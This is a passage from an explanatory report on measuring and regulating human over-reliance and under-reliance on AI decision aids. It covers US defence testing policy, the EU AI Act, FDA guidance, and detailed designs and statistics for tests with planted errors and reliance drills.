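Test organizations also need people who can apply the guidance. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study for the US Air Force, listed human systems integration and the AI testing workforce among the areas where the service fell short. It recommended appointing a senior champion for AI testing with extensive experience of human systems integration. The 2024 framework and the 2025 guidebooks supplied some of the missing advice on how to test people.

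Between the publication of the two guidebooks, however, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered cuts to the Pentagon office that oversees operational testing. In a May 2025 memo, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), he argued that the office had redundant and non-essential functions that slowed the delivery of weapons. According to DefenseScoop, the memo cut the office by more than half, from 82 civilians and 12 military staff to 30 civilians and 15 military staff. The office kept the functions that the law gives it.

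*Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reviewed the changes. In 2025, the test office cut the number of programmes it oversees, for several reasons. GAO asked whether Congress needs explicit requirements to ensure the office still oversees programmes outside the major acquisition process, including classified ones and those on a faster route for prototyping and fielding. This matters for decision aids because they are often software that the armed forces can buy quickly, and some are secret. A targeting tool could therefore reach its operators without this office examining how they use it, although the service that bought it might still run its own tests.

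In August 2026 the Office of Senator Warren (2026) published a letter to Hegseth quoting GAO's finding that the reorganisation had reduced the test office's capacity to oversee operational testing. Warren is a political opponent of the administration, and her letter calls the decision reckless, but the finding comes from GAO, the federal auditor.

The pressure for speed has continued. Greenberg Traurig's *Pentagon Seeks To Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* (2026) describes a memo of 30 September 2026 that gives the Pentagon's office for unmanned systems a central role in autonomy, including work on a new buying process built around rapid testing and fielding. Fast testing can still be done well, and the guidebooks recommend earlier contact with real operators. But habits such as complacency may take weeks or months to appear, so a two-day test would miss them.

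### International texts on military AI

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, calls on states to train the people who use or approve military AI to understand its capabilities and limitations, so that they can judge when to use it and reduce the risk of automation bias. It also calls for rigorous testing throughout a system's life. Dozens of states have endorsed the declaration, but it is not legally binding.

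Unlike the autonomy guidebook, the declaration covers decision support as well as weapons. But its remedy is mainly training, and a state could meet the commitment by giving officers a lecture on automation bias. The declaration does not require states to test whether the officers then catch more of the software's mistakes.

A UN group of government experts has also been negotiating a text on lethal autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular types of weapon. The draft, which is not binding, includes automation bias among the risks that states should reduce. It covers weapons that can select and attack targets without further human action, whereas operators of decision-support tools make that choice themselves.

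### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is the main binding law that names automation bias. Article 14 requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, and disregard or override it. They must also be able to "remain aware" of the tendency to rely on it too much, particularly when it gives recommendations to human decision-makers.

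Operators who are aware of automation bias may still fail to resist it. Many students in the capsule experiment accepted the aid's wrong diagnosis despite an explicit warning that it could make mistakes. A company could put a similar warning on the screen and claim to have made operators aware. Regulators might reject that claim because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, but the article includes no test of effectiveness.

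Other parts of the Act help a little. Organisations that use high-risk systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Makers must test the systems against metrics and probability thresholds defined beforehand, but they choose the thresholds themselves and need not include one for how often operators accept a mistake. For some systems that identify people from biometric data, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. If each person missed 20% of false matches and their mistakes were independent, only 4% would get past both. But both check a match proposed by the same software, so their mistakes are unlikely to be independent and the figure could be much higher.

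The rules for high-risk systems were due to take effect in August 2026, but the EU postponed most of them. The postponed rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, such as selecting job applicants, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers (National Law Review, 2026, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*). As of late 2026, Article 14 is law, but companies don't yet have to comply with it. Once they do, it will still not apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so it would not cover another system like Lavender.

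### Medical devices

Medical regulators have more experience of testing how people use equipment. In its 2016 guidance on human factors, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) advises manufacturers to first identify the critical tasks, where a user's mistake could cause serious harm. They should then watch representative users perform those tasks with the finished device in realistic conditions, and investigate every mistake. The FDA recommends testing at least 15 people from each group of users, so a company would test radiologists and technicians separately if both use its software.

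Such a test is good for finding a confusing button or a badly worded warning, but 15 people are too few to measure automation bias precisely. If one radiologist in ten would accept a particular mistake by the software, there is about a 21% chance that none of the 15 would, and the company might then think the problem did not exist. The test may not reveal anything about automation bias if the software gives only correct advice. The FDA's guidance, which was not written for AI, does not specify how many wrong recommendations to include.

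Under a 2016 US law, software that gives recommendations to health professionals is not legally a medical device if it meets several conditions. One is that professionals can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that the software's makers do not intend them to rely mainly on it. Software that analyses medical images does not qualify, so software that reads mammograms is not exempt.

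The exemption depends on what the maker intends and on whether doctors can check the software's advice, not on whether they do. A prescribing aid could therefore qualify even if its users rarely check its advice, and Lyell and colleagues' experiment suggests that such software makes people check less.

### Limits that nobody has set

None of these documents sets a maximum rate for accepting incorrect advice or for rejecting correct advice. The February 2025 guidebook names both biases, but the Political Declaration, the UN draft and Article 14 name only automation bias. An organisation could therefore comply with those three by making its operators distrust everything the software recommends.

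There is a good reason not to set one limit for every tool. Suppose a regulator allowed operators to accept no more than 30% of a tool's mistakes:

| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes by the tool in 1,000 cases | 100 | 10 |
| Share of mistakes that operators accept | 20% | 60% |
| Accepted mistakes in 1,000 cases | 20 | 6 |
| Result under a 30% limit | Pass | Fail |

The regulator would approve the tool that leads to more than three times as many accepted mistakes. A limit on accepted mistakes per 1,000 cases would avoid this problem, but it would ignore how operators would have done without the tool and how serious the mistakes are, so six needless biopsies would count the same as six wrongful strikes.

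A hospital or an armed force can still set limits for a particular tool and job, and should do so before the test. If it waits for the results, a manager who has already paid for the software may decide that whatever rate the operators achieved is acceptable.

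## How to design a test that includes the operator's biases

Suppose an army is about to buy an aid that flags vehicles in drone footage as hostile. An operator can look at the footage, a map of friendly units and a log of intercepted radio traffic. She then nominates the vehicle for a strike, clears it or refers it to a colleague. The army wants to know how many of the aid's mistakes operators will catch and how much of its good advice they will use.

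Suppose 50 of every 1,000 vehicles are hostile. The aid correctly labels 45 of these as hostile, misses the other 5 and wrongly labels 15 harmless vehicles as hostile, so it is wrong 2% of the time. A tester would need real figures like these before planning a test.

### Operators alone, the aid alone, and both together

To find out what the aid changes, testers need to know how well operators do alone, the aid does alone and operators do with the aid. Suppose operators nominate 20% of the harmless vehicles that the aid has wrongly labelled. If they would have nominated 8% of the same vehicles without a label, the label accounts for 12 of the 20 percentage points and the operators' own mistakes account for the other 8.

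Each operator judges one set of vehicles alone and a similar set with the aid. Half the operators start with the aid, and half have the two sets swapped between conditions, so that neither practice nor an easier set favours one condition. A hospital can show radiologists the same scans twice if it waits long enough between readings, as Kim and colleagues did in their aneurysm study. But it may lack correct answers to score doctors against, especially for treatment advice, because nobody knows the best dose for many treatments.

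Testers can easily measure the aid's accuracy on its own unless they alter its output. If an aid is normally right about 98 of 100 vehicles, testers might alter its advice so that it is wrong about 10. Operators who then get 94 right have improved on the altered advice, which was right about 90, but the unaltered aid would have got 98 right without them.

Testers could add a fourth condition in which some operators see the same labels attributed to a human analyst. This would help show whether operators are careless with the machine's recommendations in particular or with any recommendation.

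### Who takes part, and in what order

The army should recruit people who will use the aid, including some who have just finished training. For example, it might recruit 40 operators, half of them new to the job.

| Session | Vehicles per operator | Aid's mistakes | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Without the aid (half the operators do this after session 2) | 200 | | Baseline |
| 2. With the aid | 200 | 3 false labels, 1 miss | Realistic use |
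| A month of training exercises with the aid | | | Time for habits to form |
| 3. With the aid | 200 | 3 false labels, 1 miss | Effect of longer use |
| 4. With the aid | 100 | About 10 | Pressure and base rates |

Session 4 comes last because so many mistakes would make operators warier in any later session. Operators have two minutes for each of 50 vehicles and 20 seconds for each of the other 50. During half of each block they also have to answer radio messages, which raises their workload.

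To test whether operators take account of the base rate, the army gives half of them a set of 100 vehicles with 15 hostile and the other half a set with 30 hostile, and tells each group its number. In both groups, the aid labels 80% of the hostile vehicles and about 7% of the others as hostile. A "hostile" label is therefore right about 67% of the time in the first group and 83% in the second, so the second group should accept these labels more readily.

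Stakes are the hardest to vary, because operators know that nobody will die in the test. Testers can raise the stakes by putting civilians near some vehicles and making operators defend some of their decisions to a senior officer. Two levels each of experience, workload, time, stakes, base rate and length of use make 64 combinations, so a test with 40 operators can't measure them all. A hospital might replace the 20-second limit with a long list of waiting scans, which is closer to the pressure its doctors feel.

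### Mistakes that operators could catch

Every planted error should come with evidence against it. If the aid labels a friendly supply truck as hostile, for instance, the map could show a friendly convoy on that road. Testers should first try the cases on a few experienced operators who don't have the aid. If these operators also misidentify the truck, accepting the aid's label is not a sign of bias.

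The test also needs correct advice that looks wrong, to reveal operators who doubt the aid too readily. Suppose the aid labels a farm lorry as hostile, and the operator can confirm from the radio log that it is carrying a rocket launcher. An operator who judges the lorry only by its appearance will reject the correct advice.

Planted errors should resemble the ones the tool makes. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, suggest mapping each point where information passes between person and machine and asking how the exchange could go wrong. A tool might fail persistently on one kind of input, give different answers to the same input or change its answer after a tiny change in the image. Testers might find that this aid confuses tarpaulins with camouflage nets and often changes its answer at dusk.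 The method is untested for choosing planted errors, but it would produce a better list than guesswork.

The test cases also need to vary as much as the real ones will. Before the 2003 Iraq war, the Army tested Patriot in a few intercept flights against aircraft, tens of passes by live aircraft and hundreds of simulated trajectories. According to Razin and Alexander (2024), in *Developing AI Trust*, friendly aircraft then flew tens of thousands of sorties, many with features that the tests had not covered.

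Testers in a field exercise need a way to control when the tool fails. The Modern War Institute describes a study in which West Point cadets gave spoken orders to a robot they believed was autonomous, while a researcher steered it by remote control. With this method, testers can choose each mistake, but they learn little about the mistakes the real software would make. The U.S. Army's *Research suggests Soldiers, AI are trusting one another* describes the Wingman simulator, which runs a robotic vehicle's actual software in a virtual setting with a human crew. Testers can then see the software's own mistakes but have less control over them.

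Testers should use the interface that operators will have in service. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), participants were asked to tell enemy combatants from civilians with a robot's advice. They trusted the most human-like virtual robot modestly more than the least human-like one.

### Unsafe advice in a simulated intensive care unit

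*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) gives a good example of planted errors in a hospital test. Thirty-eight doctors took turns in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a patient chart and a researcher playing the nurse. In each of six cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, the doctor chose doses of two treatments, saw a recommendation presented as an AI's and chose again. The doctor then said whether to stop the AI's doses if a machine were about to give them automatically.

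Four of the six recommendations were safe and two were dangerously high or low. The first was always safe, to give doctors some initial trust in the system. Doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. Including requests for a senior doctor's opinion raises the figure for unsafe recommendations to 92%. The paper's abstract compares this 92% with the 29%, which exaggerates the difference because the 29% does not appear to include such requests.

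These doctors resisted bad advice much better than the radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' mammography experiment, but their test was easier. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that using extreme doses may have made the doctors look better at stopping unsafe advice than they are. The doctors also had no time limit, knew that nobody had yet tried the AI on new patients, and had committed to their own doses before seeing its advice. The 29% is hard to interpret as under-reliance, because the best doses for an individual patient are unknown and a doctor's own plan may have been just as good.

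The 19 doctors whose eye-tracking glasses produced usable data looked at unsafe recommendations 37% more than at safe ones. They did not look back at the chart or monitor any more often, perhaps because they had already examined the patient. In one of the two unsafe cases, the "nurse" also made three scripted attempts to change the doctor's mind, which rarely worked. A military test could give this role to an impatient commander, who might be harder to resist.

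### What to measure

Each measure can reveal a particular bias, but each also has an innocent explanation that testers should rule out first.

| Measure | What it could reveal | What to check first |
|---|---|---|
| False labels accepted | Over-reliance, through commission errors | How often operators nominate the same vehicles without a label |
| Correct but surprising labels rejected | Under-reliance, or algorithm aversion if operators accept the same label from an analyst | Whether the evidence supported the label |
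| Hostile vehicles missed when the aid is silent | Omission errors | How often operators miss the same vehicles without the aid |
| Evidence opened, and what operators remember of it | Skipped checks, or looking without noticing | Whether they needed that evidence |
| Decision time | Unthinking acceptance, if operators take no longer when the evidence contradicts the aid | Whether the contradiction was obvious at a glance |
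| Decisions per hour | More errors in total because of a higher volume | Whether the extra decisions were worth making |
| Civilians near the vehicles nominated | Risk compensation | Whether the aid really made operators more accurate |

For the fourth measure, testers can stop the simulation after some decisions and ask the operator what the map or radio log showed, as Manzey and colleagues did in their space capsule simulation. They should do this after correct recommendations as well as wrong ones, or the question will reveal that the recommendation was wrong.

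The last measure needs a comparison of similar cases. Suppose operators without the aid nominate 20% of hostile vehicles that have civilians nearby and refer the rest to a colleague, while operators with the aid nominate 35%. If the aid has made them better at telling hostile vehicles from harmless ones, they may be right to refer fewer. If their accuracy hasn't changed, they are taking more risk, and an interview might show whether they feel safer or expect the aid to be blamed for mistakes.

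Testers should report results for good and bad AI advice separately. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025) describes a study in which 450 nursing students and a dozen licensed nurses rated how worried they were about past intensive-care patients. With the AI's most accurate predictions, they distinguished emergencies from other cases 53% to 67% better than they did without AI. With its most misleading predictions, they did 96% to 120% worse. A fall of more than 100% presumably means they worried more about the patients who were not emergencies than about those who were. The developers of the study's testing method wrote the article, and they concede that the method is slower and more expensive than testing the AI alone.

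The army also needs an overall figure. To calculate it, the army can weight each result by how often that kind of advice will occur. Suppose operators accept 25% of the aid's mistakes and reject 3% of its correct outputs. If the aid makes 20 mistakes in 1,000 real cases, operators would accept about 5 of them and reject about 29 of the 980 correct outputs. Most of the wrong decisions would come from rejecting good advice, even though 25% is a much higher error rate than 3%. Whether those rejections would also cause most of the harm depends on how many of the wrong decisions were missed targets and how many were wrongful strikes.

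### How many trials are enough

If operators accept none of the planted errors in 30 independent trials, their true acceptance rate could still be close to 10%. The 95% upper bound is 9.5%, the highest rate at which 30 trials without an acceptance would occur at least 5% of the time. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives nearly the same bound, so showing that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 trials without an acceptance.

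Ten trials with the same operator are not independent, because some people accept almost everything and others almost nothing. Statisticians allow for this with a formula:

*effective number of trials = total trials ÷ (1 + (errors per operator − 1) × correlation)*

The correlation measures how alike one person's responses are, from 0 if they are no more alike than different people's to 1 if each person always responds in the same way. Twelve operators who each see 10 planted errors provide 120 trials. If the correlation is 0.2, these give about as much information as 43 independent trials. The table compares this with other test designs, assuming that operators accept 20% of the errors.

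| Operators | Errors each | Total trials | Effective number | Margin of error, in percentage points | Cases per operator if the tool errs in 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 10 | 120 | 43 | ±12 | 500 |
| 12 | 50 | 600 | 56 | ±11 | 2,500 |
| 40 | 3 | 120 | 86 | ±8 | 150 |
| 120 | 1 | 120 | 120 | ±7 | 50 |

Showing the same 12 people more errors hardly helps, because their responses can never provide more information than 60 independent trials. Spreading the errors over more people works much better and keeps the total number of cases at 6,000. But every additional operator needs recruiting and training, which may cost more than the test itself.

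The correlation of 0.2 is only an assumption, and testers should estimate the real figure in a pilot. If it were 0.5, the 120 trials with 12 operators would be equivalent to only 22 independent trials. Festor and colleagues appear to have calculated their error bars as if all 76 unsafe trials were independent. This makes little difference because each doctor saw only two. With a correlation of 0.2, the 76 trials would be equivalent to about 63 independent ones, and the range for the 83% would widen by about a percentage point at each end.

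Results can also depend on which errors testers choose. If every operator sees the same three false labels and one of them is unusually subtle, nearly everyone may miss it, and testing more operators won't correct for that. Different operators should therefore see different errors.

Comparing novices with experts takes more people than estimating one rate. Suppose 20 novices and 20 experts each see three errors, and novices accept 30% of them while experts accept 10%. The margin of error on the difference would be about 16 points, so the test would detect this 20-point gap but would probably miss a 10-point one. Comparing the same operators under two conditions, such as 20 seconds and two minutes per vehicle, is more precise because each operator's general tendency to accept advice largely cancels out.

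### Enough errors without a warning

If the tool errs in 2% of cases, an operator who spends a minute on each case would need more than eight hours to see 10 errors. Particular kinds of error take even longer to appear. The vehicle aid misses a hostile vehicle only once in 200 cases, so each operator would need 2,000 cases to see 10 misses. Testers could instead plant 10 errors in 50 cases, but operators would then be using an aid that fails 20% of the time, which might make them more watchful. In the capsule experiment, one early failure was enough to make most students catch the next.

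One way to avoid this is to count only the first error each operator sees, because no earlier planted error has made them more wary. If none of 40 operators accepted it, the upper bound on the acceptance rate would be about 7%. However, each operator then provides only one result, after perhaps an hour of correct advice.

Another option is to spread the test over ordinary training. At 25 cases a day, 500 cases take 20 working days. This also gives complacency time to develop. However, operators may tell one another about the mistakes they have found, and the army must keep the aid and its staff in place for a month.

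Testers can save time by leaving out easy cases, such as empty roads on which the aid correctly reports nothing, but the test then loses the long quiet periods that make people bad at monitoring. Testers could also randomly assign operators to aids that err in 2%, 5% or 10% of cases and measure how acceptance changes with the error rate. If acceptance changes little, results from tests with many errors are more credible. This requires many more operators, because each group must encounter enough errors.

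The army's four sessions are a compromise between realism and precision. Sessions 2 and 3 show how operators behave at a realistic error rate, though with a wide margin of error, while session 4 gives more precise comparisons among operators who have learned to expect mistakes.

### Simulating the operators

An army can't use real people to test every way of dividing the work between operator and aid. Singh and Szajnfarber's *A New Test & Evaluation Regime for Human-AI Systems* (2025) proposes comparing the options first in a computer simulation. In their simulation, a ground vehicle crosses a mined area while a drone scans the roads ahead. A person or an AI judges whether each road is clear, and a person or an AI chooses the route. In one arrangement the person must approve the AI's judgement, while in another the AI can overrule the person if it is clearly more confident.

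Changing the arrangement significantly changed the results even when the AI was technically just as good. Making the map larger, with the same density of mines, also greatly changed how well some arrangements did compared with others. A tool that works well on a small training range may therefore need another test before an army uses it over a whole region.

The simulation contained no real operators. In one arrangement, the simulated person requires less confidence from the AI after each correct judgement, and 20% more after the vehicle hits a mine. This rule is a reasonable guess about how trust changes, but real people may behave differently. Statistical significance means little in a simulation, because researchers can repeat the runs until even a tiny difference becomes significant.

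A simpler test shows what testers might learn. Singh and Szajnfarber, in *Understanding the Tradeoffs of Human-AI System Architecting*, report that an AI working alone took 76 minutes on average to cross a minefield and hit 0.26 mines per crossing. With a person approving its judgements, it took 102 minutes and hit none. Their slides give both 137 and 212 minutes for people working alone, so it is unclear how much time the combination saves them.

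Singh's dissertation, *Why Architectures that Ignore Humans Fail to Satisfy Policy Objectives* (2026), presents such simulations as a way to choose which arrangements to test with people. It reports that some arrangements were sensitive to changes in trust, so testers should measure trust. For the vehicle aid, a simulation could compare showing the label immediately, showing it after the operator's first judgement, and letting the aid decide which vehicles she sees first. The 40 operators could then try the two most promising arrangements.

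### From live exercises to virtual experiments

US Army researchers have tried to make virtual tests more realistic by basing them on live exercises. In *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems*, Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues (2025) describe six events involving 114 soldiers and systems such as armed drones and four-legged robots. The events included a tabletop wargame, mock battles over three weeks and live firing.

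The researchers built a virtual environment using the wargame's terrain and scenarios, along with the mistakes that operators and machines had made in the wargame and mock battles. Twenty-six soldiers then used a simulated armed drone and robot in it while researchers measured their performance and reliance. This method is useful for the vehicle aid because, if the aid mislabels a fuel truck once in a live exercise, testers can recreate that moment for all 40 operators.

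A mistake that nobody notices in the exercise won't reach the virtual version. Testers can catch more of these mistakes by recording the aid's output and comparing it afterwards with what was really there.

The Army work is better evidence about how to collect data than about how soldiers behave. The 2025 paper gives no results for reliance, and the researchers were still analysing their recordings. The questionnaire they wrote to measure soldiers' trust may not measure it clearly, because the answers did not group together as expected. Such tests are also fragile. In the live-fire trial, the researchers divided 18 soldiers into three groups whose drones differed in how well they performed, but the trial ended when all three drones had broken.

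### Retesting after an update

A test result applies to one version of a tool used by people with certain habits. Razin and Alexander argue that testing AI can't be "one and done", because models drift from the conditions they were trained on, developers update them and troops find new uses for them. Pomales and Charnetzki (2025), in *Measuring and Influencing Trustworthiness of AI Enabled Systems*, likewise want the Pentagon to test continually, starting early in a system's life.

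An update can make what operators have learned about a tool's mistakes less useful, even if it makes the tool more accurate. Suppose a tool that labels vehicles makes 20 mistakes in 1,000 cases, mostly at dusk. Operators have learned to check its labels at dusk, so they catch 16 of the mistakes and accept 4. The new version makes only 10 mistakes, but they are scattered across the day. Operators catch just 2 and accept 8, twice as many as before.

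A full test after every update would be too expensive. The army could first run the old and new versions on a stored set of cases, which needs no operators, and see where their output differs. If the new version makes the same kinds of mistake less often, a short check may be enough. If it makes new kinds of mistake, operators should try those cases before the update reaches the field.

Between tests, the army can monitor operators for unusual patterns of acceptance, as Larwood and colleagues suggest. A rise in the acceptance rate from 85% to 99% could mean that operators have stopped checking, but it could also mean that the aid has improved, so it is a reason to investigate.

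### Reliance drills

Once a tool is in service, an organisation can test its staff by occasionally inserting a mistake into its output. Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, compare this with the fake scam emails that companies send to see whether employees click on them. The organisation would choose what kind of mistake to introduce, assess the risks, run the drill, check for harm and then help anyone who missed the mistake.

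In one hospital example, an AI drafts doctors' replies to patients. As a drill, the system adds a small but medically important error to about one in every thousand emails. If the doctor tries to send the email without fixing the error, the system blocks it and shows her what she missed. Doctors can suspend the drills when a reply is urgent.

Drills largely avoid the problem of planting too many errors. If the AI errs in 2% of emails, a drill adds one mistake to about 20 real ones in every thousand emails, which should hardly change how much doctors trust the AI. The hospital also knows which email contains the planted mistake, which it doesn't know for the real ones.

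One error in a thousand also gives little information about any one person. A doctor who sends 50 AI-drafted emails on each of 220 working days would face about 11 drills a year. If she normally catches 90% of mistakes, there is a 69% chance that she will miss at least one. Hunter and colleagues would flag her as potentially over-reliant after a single miss, which seems harsh. A hundred doctors would face about 1,100 drills between them, enough for the hospital to see whether it has a general problem.

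Making a test more realistic can make it less safe. A drill during normal work shows how people really behave, but a planted mistake might reach a patient if the safeguard meant to stop it fails. Hunter and colleagues think military command posts should run drills only in training, and they rule out live drills in nuclear command. Operators in training may be more alert than they would be on an ordinary night shift, so good results in training are less reassuring.

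Staff may also resent the deception. Hunter and colleagues warn that drills could cause anxiety and low morale, lead people to use unmonitored chatbots, or make them too sceptical of good advice. They recommend explaining the purpose after each drill. It would be fairer still to tell everyone beforehand that drills will happen, without saying when, and to promise not to discipline anyone for one failure. But operators who expect drills may dismiss a strange but correct warning as a trick, so a drill programme should also record how often they reject correct advice.

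Drills also take staff time, because someone has to design believable errors, make sure they do no harm and talk to the people who miss them. At 15 minutes each, 1,100 drills would take 275 hours a year. Hunter and colleagues propose a trial with about 150 medical students to see whether drills reduce over-reliance without making people do worse overall, but they report no results. Drills are a plausible way to monitor staff, but until someone runs such a trial, it remains unproven that they improve performance.

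### Sample pass criteria

Users' opinions are a poor basis for setting limits. In *Soldier Perspectives in AI and Autonomous Systems*, Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues (2025) asked soldiers what they would require of AI weapons. Many wanted at least 90% accuracy in telling friend from foe, and some wanted 100%. But only 5% of the vehicles in this example are hostile, so an aid that never labelled a vehicle hostile would be right 95% of the time. In two surveys, of 22 and 10 soldiers, respondents wanted an average of 70% to 80% confidence from an AI before acting. If the action is a strike, that range is consistent with counting a wrongful strike as roughly two to four times as bad as a missed target.

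Commanders have to decide how serious each mistake is, and they should do so before seeing any results. For the vehicle aid, they might choose these limits:

| Measure | The aid passes if |
|---|---|
| Total harm per 1,000 vehicles, with each mistake weighted by its seriousness | Operators do better with the aid than without it, by more than the margin of error |
| False labels accepted after a month's use | The 95% upper bound is below 20% |
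| The same, for new operators only | The 95% upper bound is below 30% |
| Correct but surprising labels rejected | The 95% upper bound is below 35% |
| Hostile vehicles missed when the aid is silent | The rate is no more than 10 points higher than without the aid, after allowing for the margin of error |
| Memory of the evidence | Operators correctly report what the map or radio log showed in 90% of spot checks |
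| Wrongful nominations per week | The number is no higher than before, at the number of decisions expected in service |

Using upper bounds prevents a test from passing just because it was too small to find a problem. With 40 operators and three false labels each, operators could accept about one in eight of these labels and still meet the 20% limit. They would usually pass if their true rate were 8%, but if it were 12% they would fail about half the time, and the army might have to pay for a larger test to find out whether the aid was acceptable.

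A hospital could use the same table, replacing missed vehicles with missed tumours and wrongful nominations with needless recalls. It might accept radiologists following the software's false marks at a higher rate, since a second scan can correct that mistake, and set a stricter limit on tumours they miss when the software doesn't mark them.

A good result on one row should not make up for failure on another. The aid can pass every other row but fail the last because of the volume effect described earlier. The commander would then have to limit how many vehicles each operator judges in an hour.
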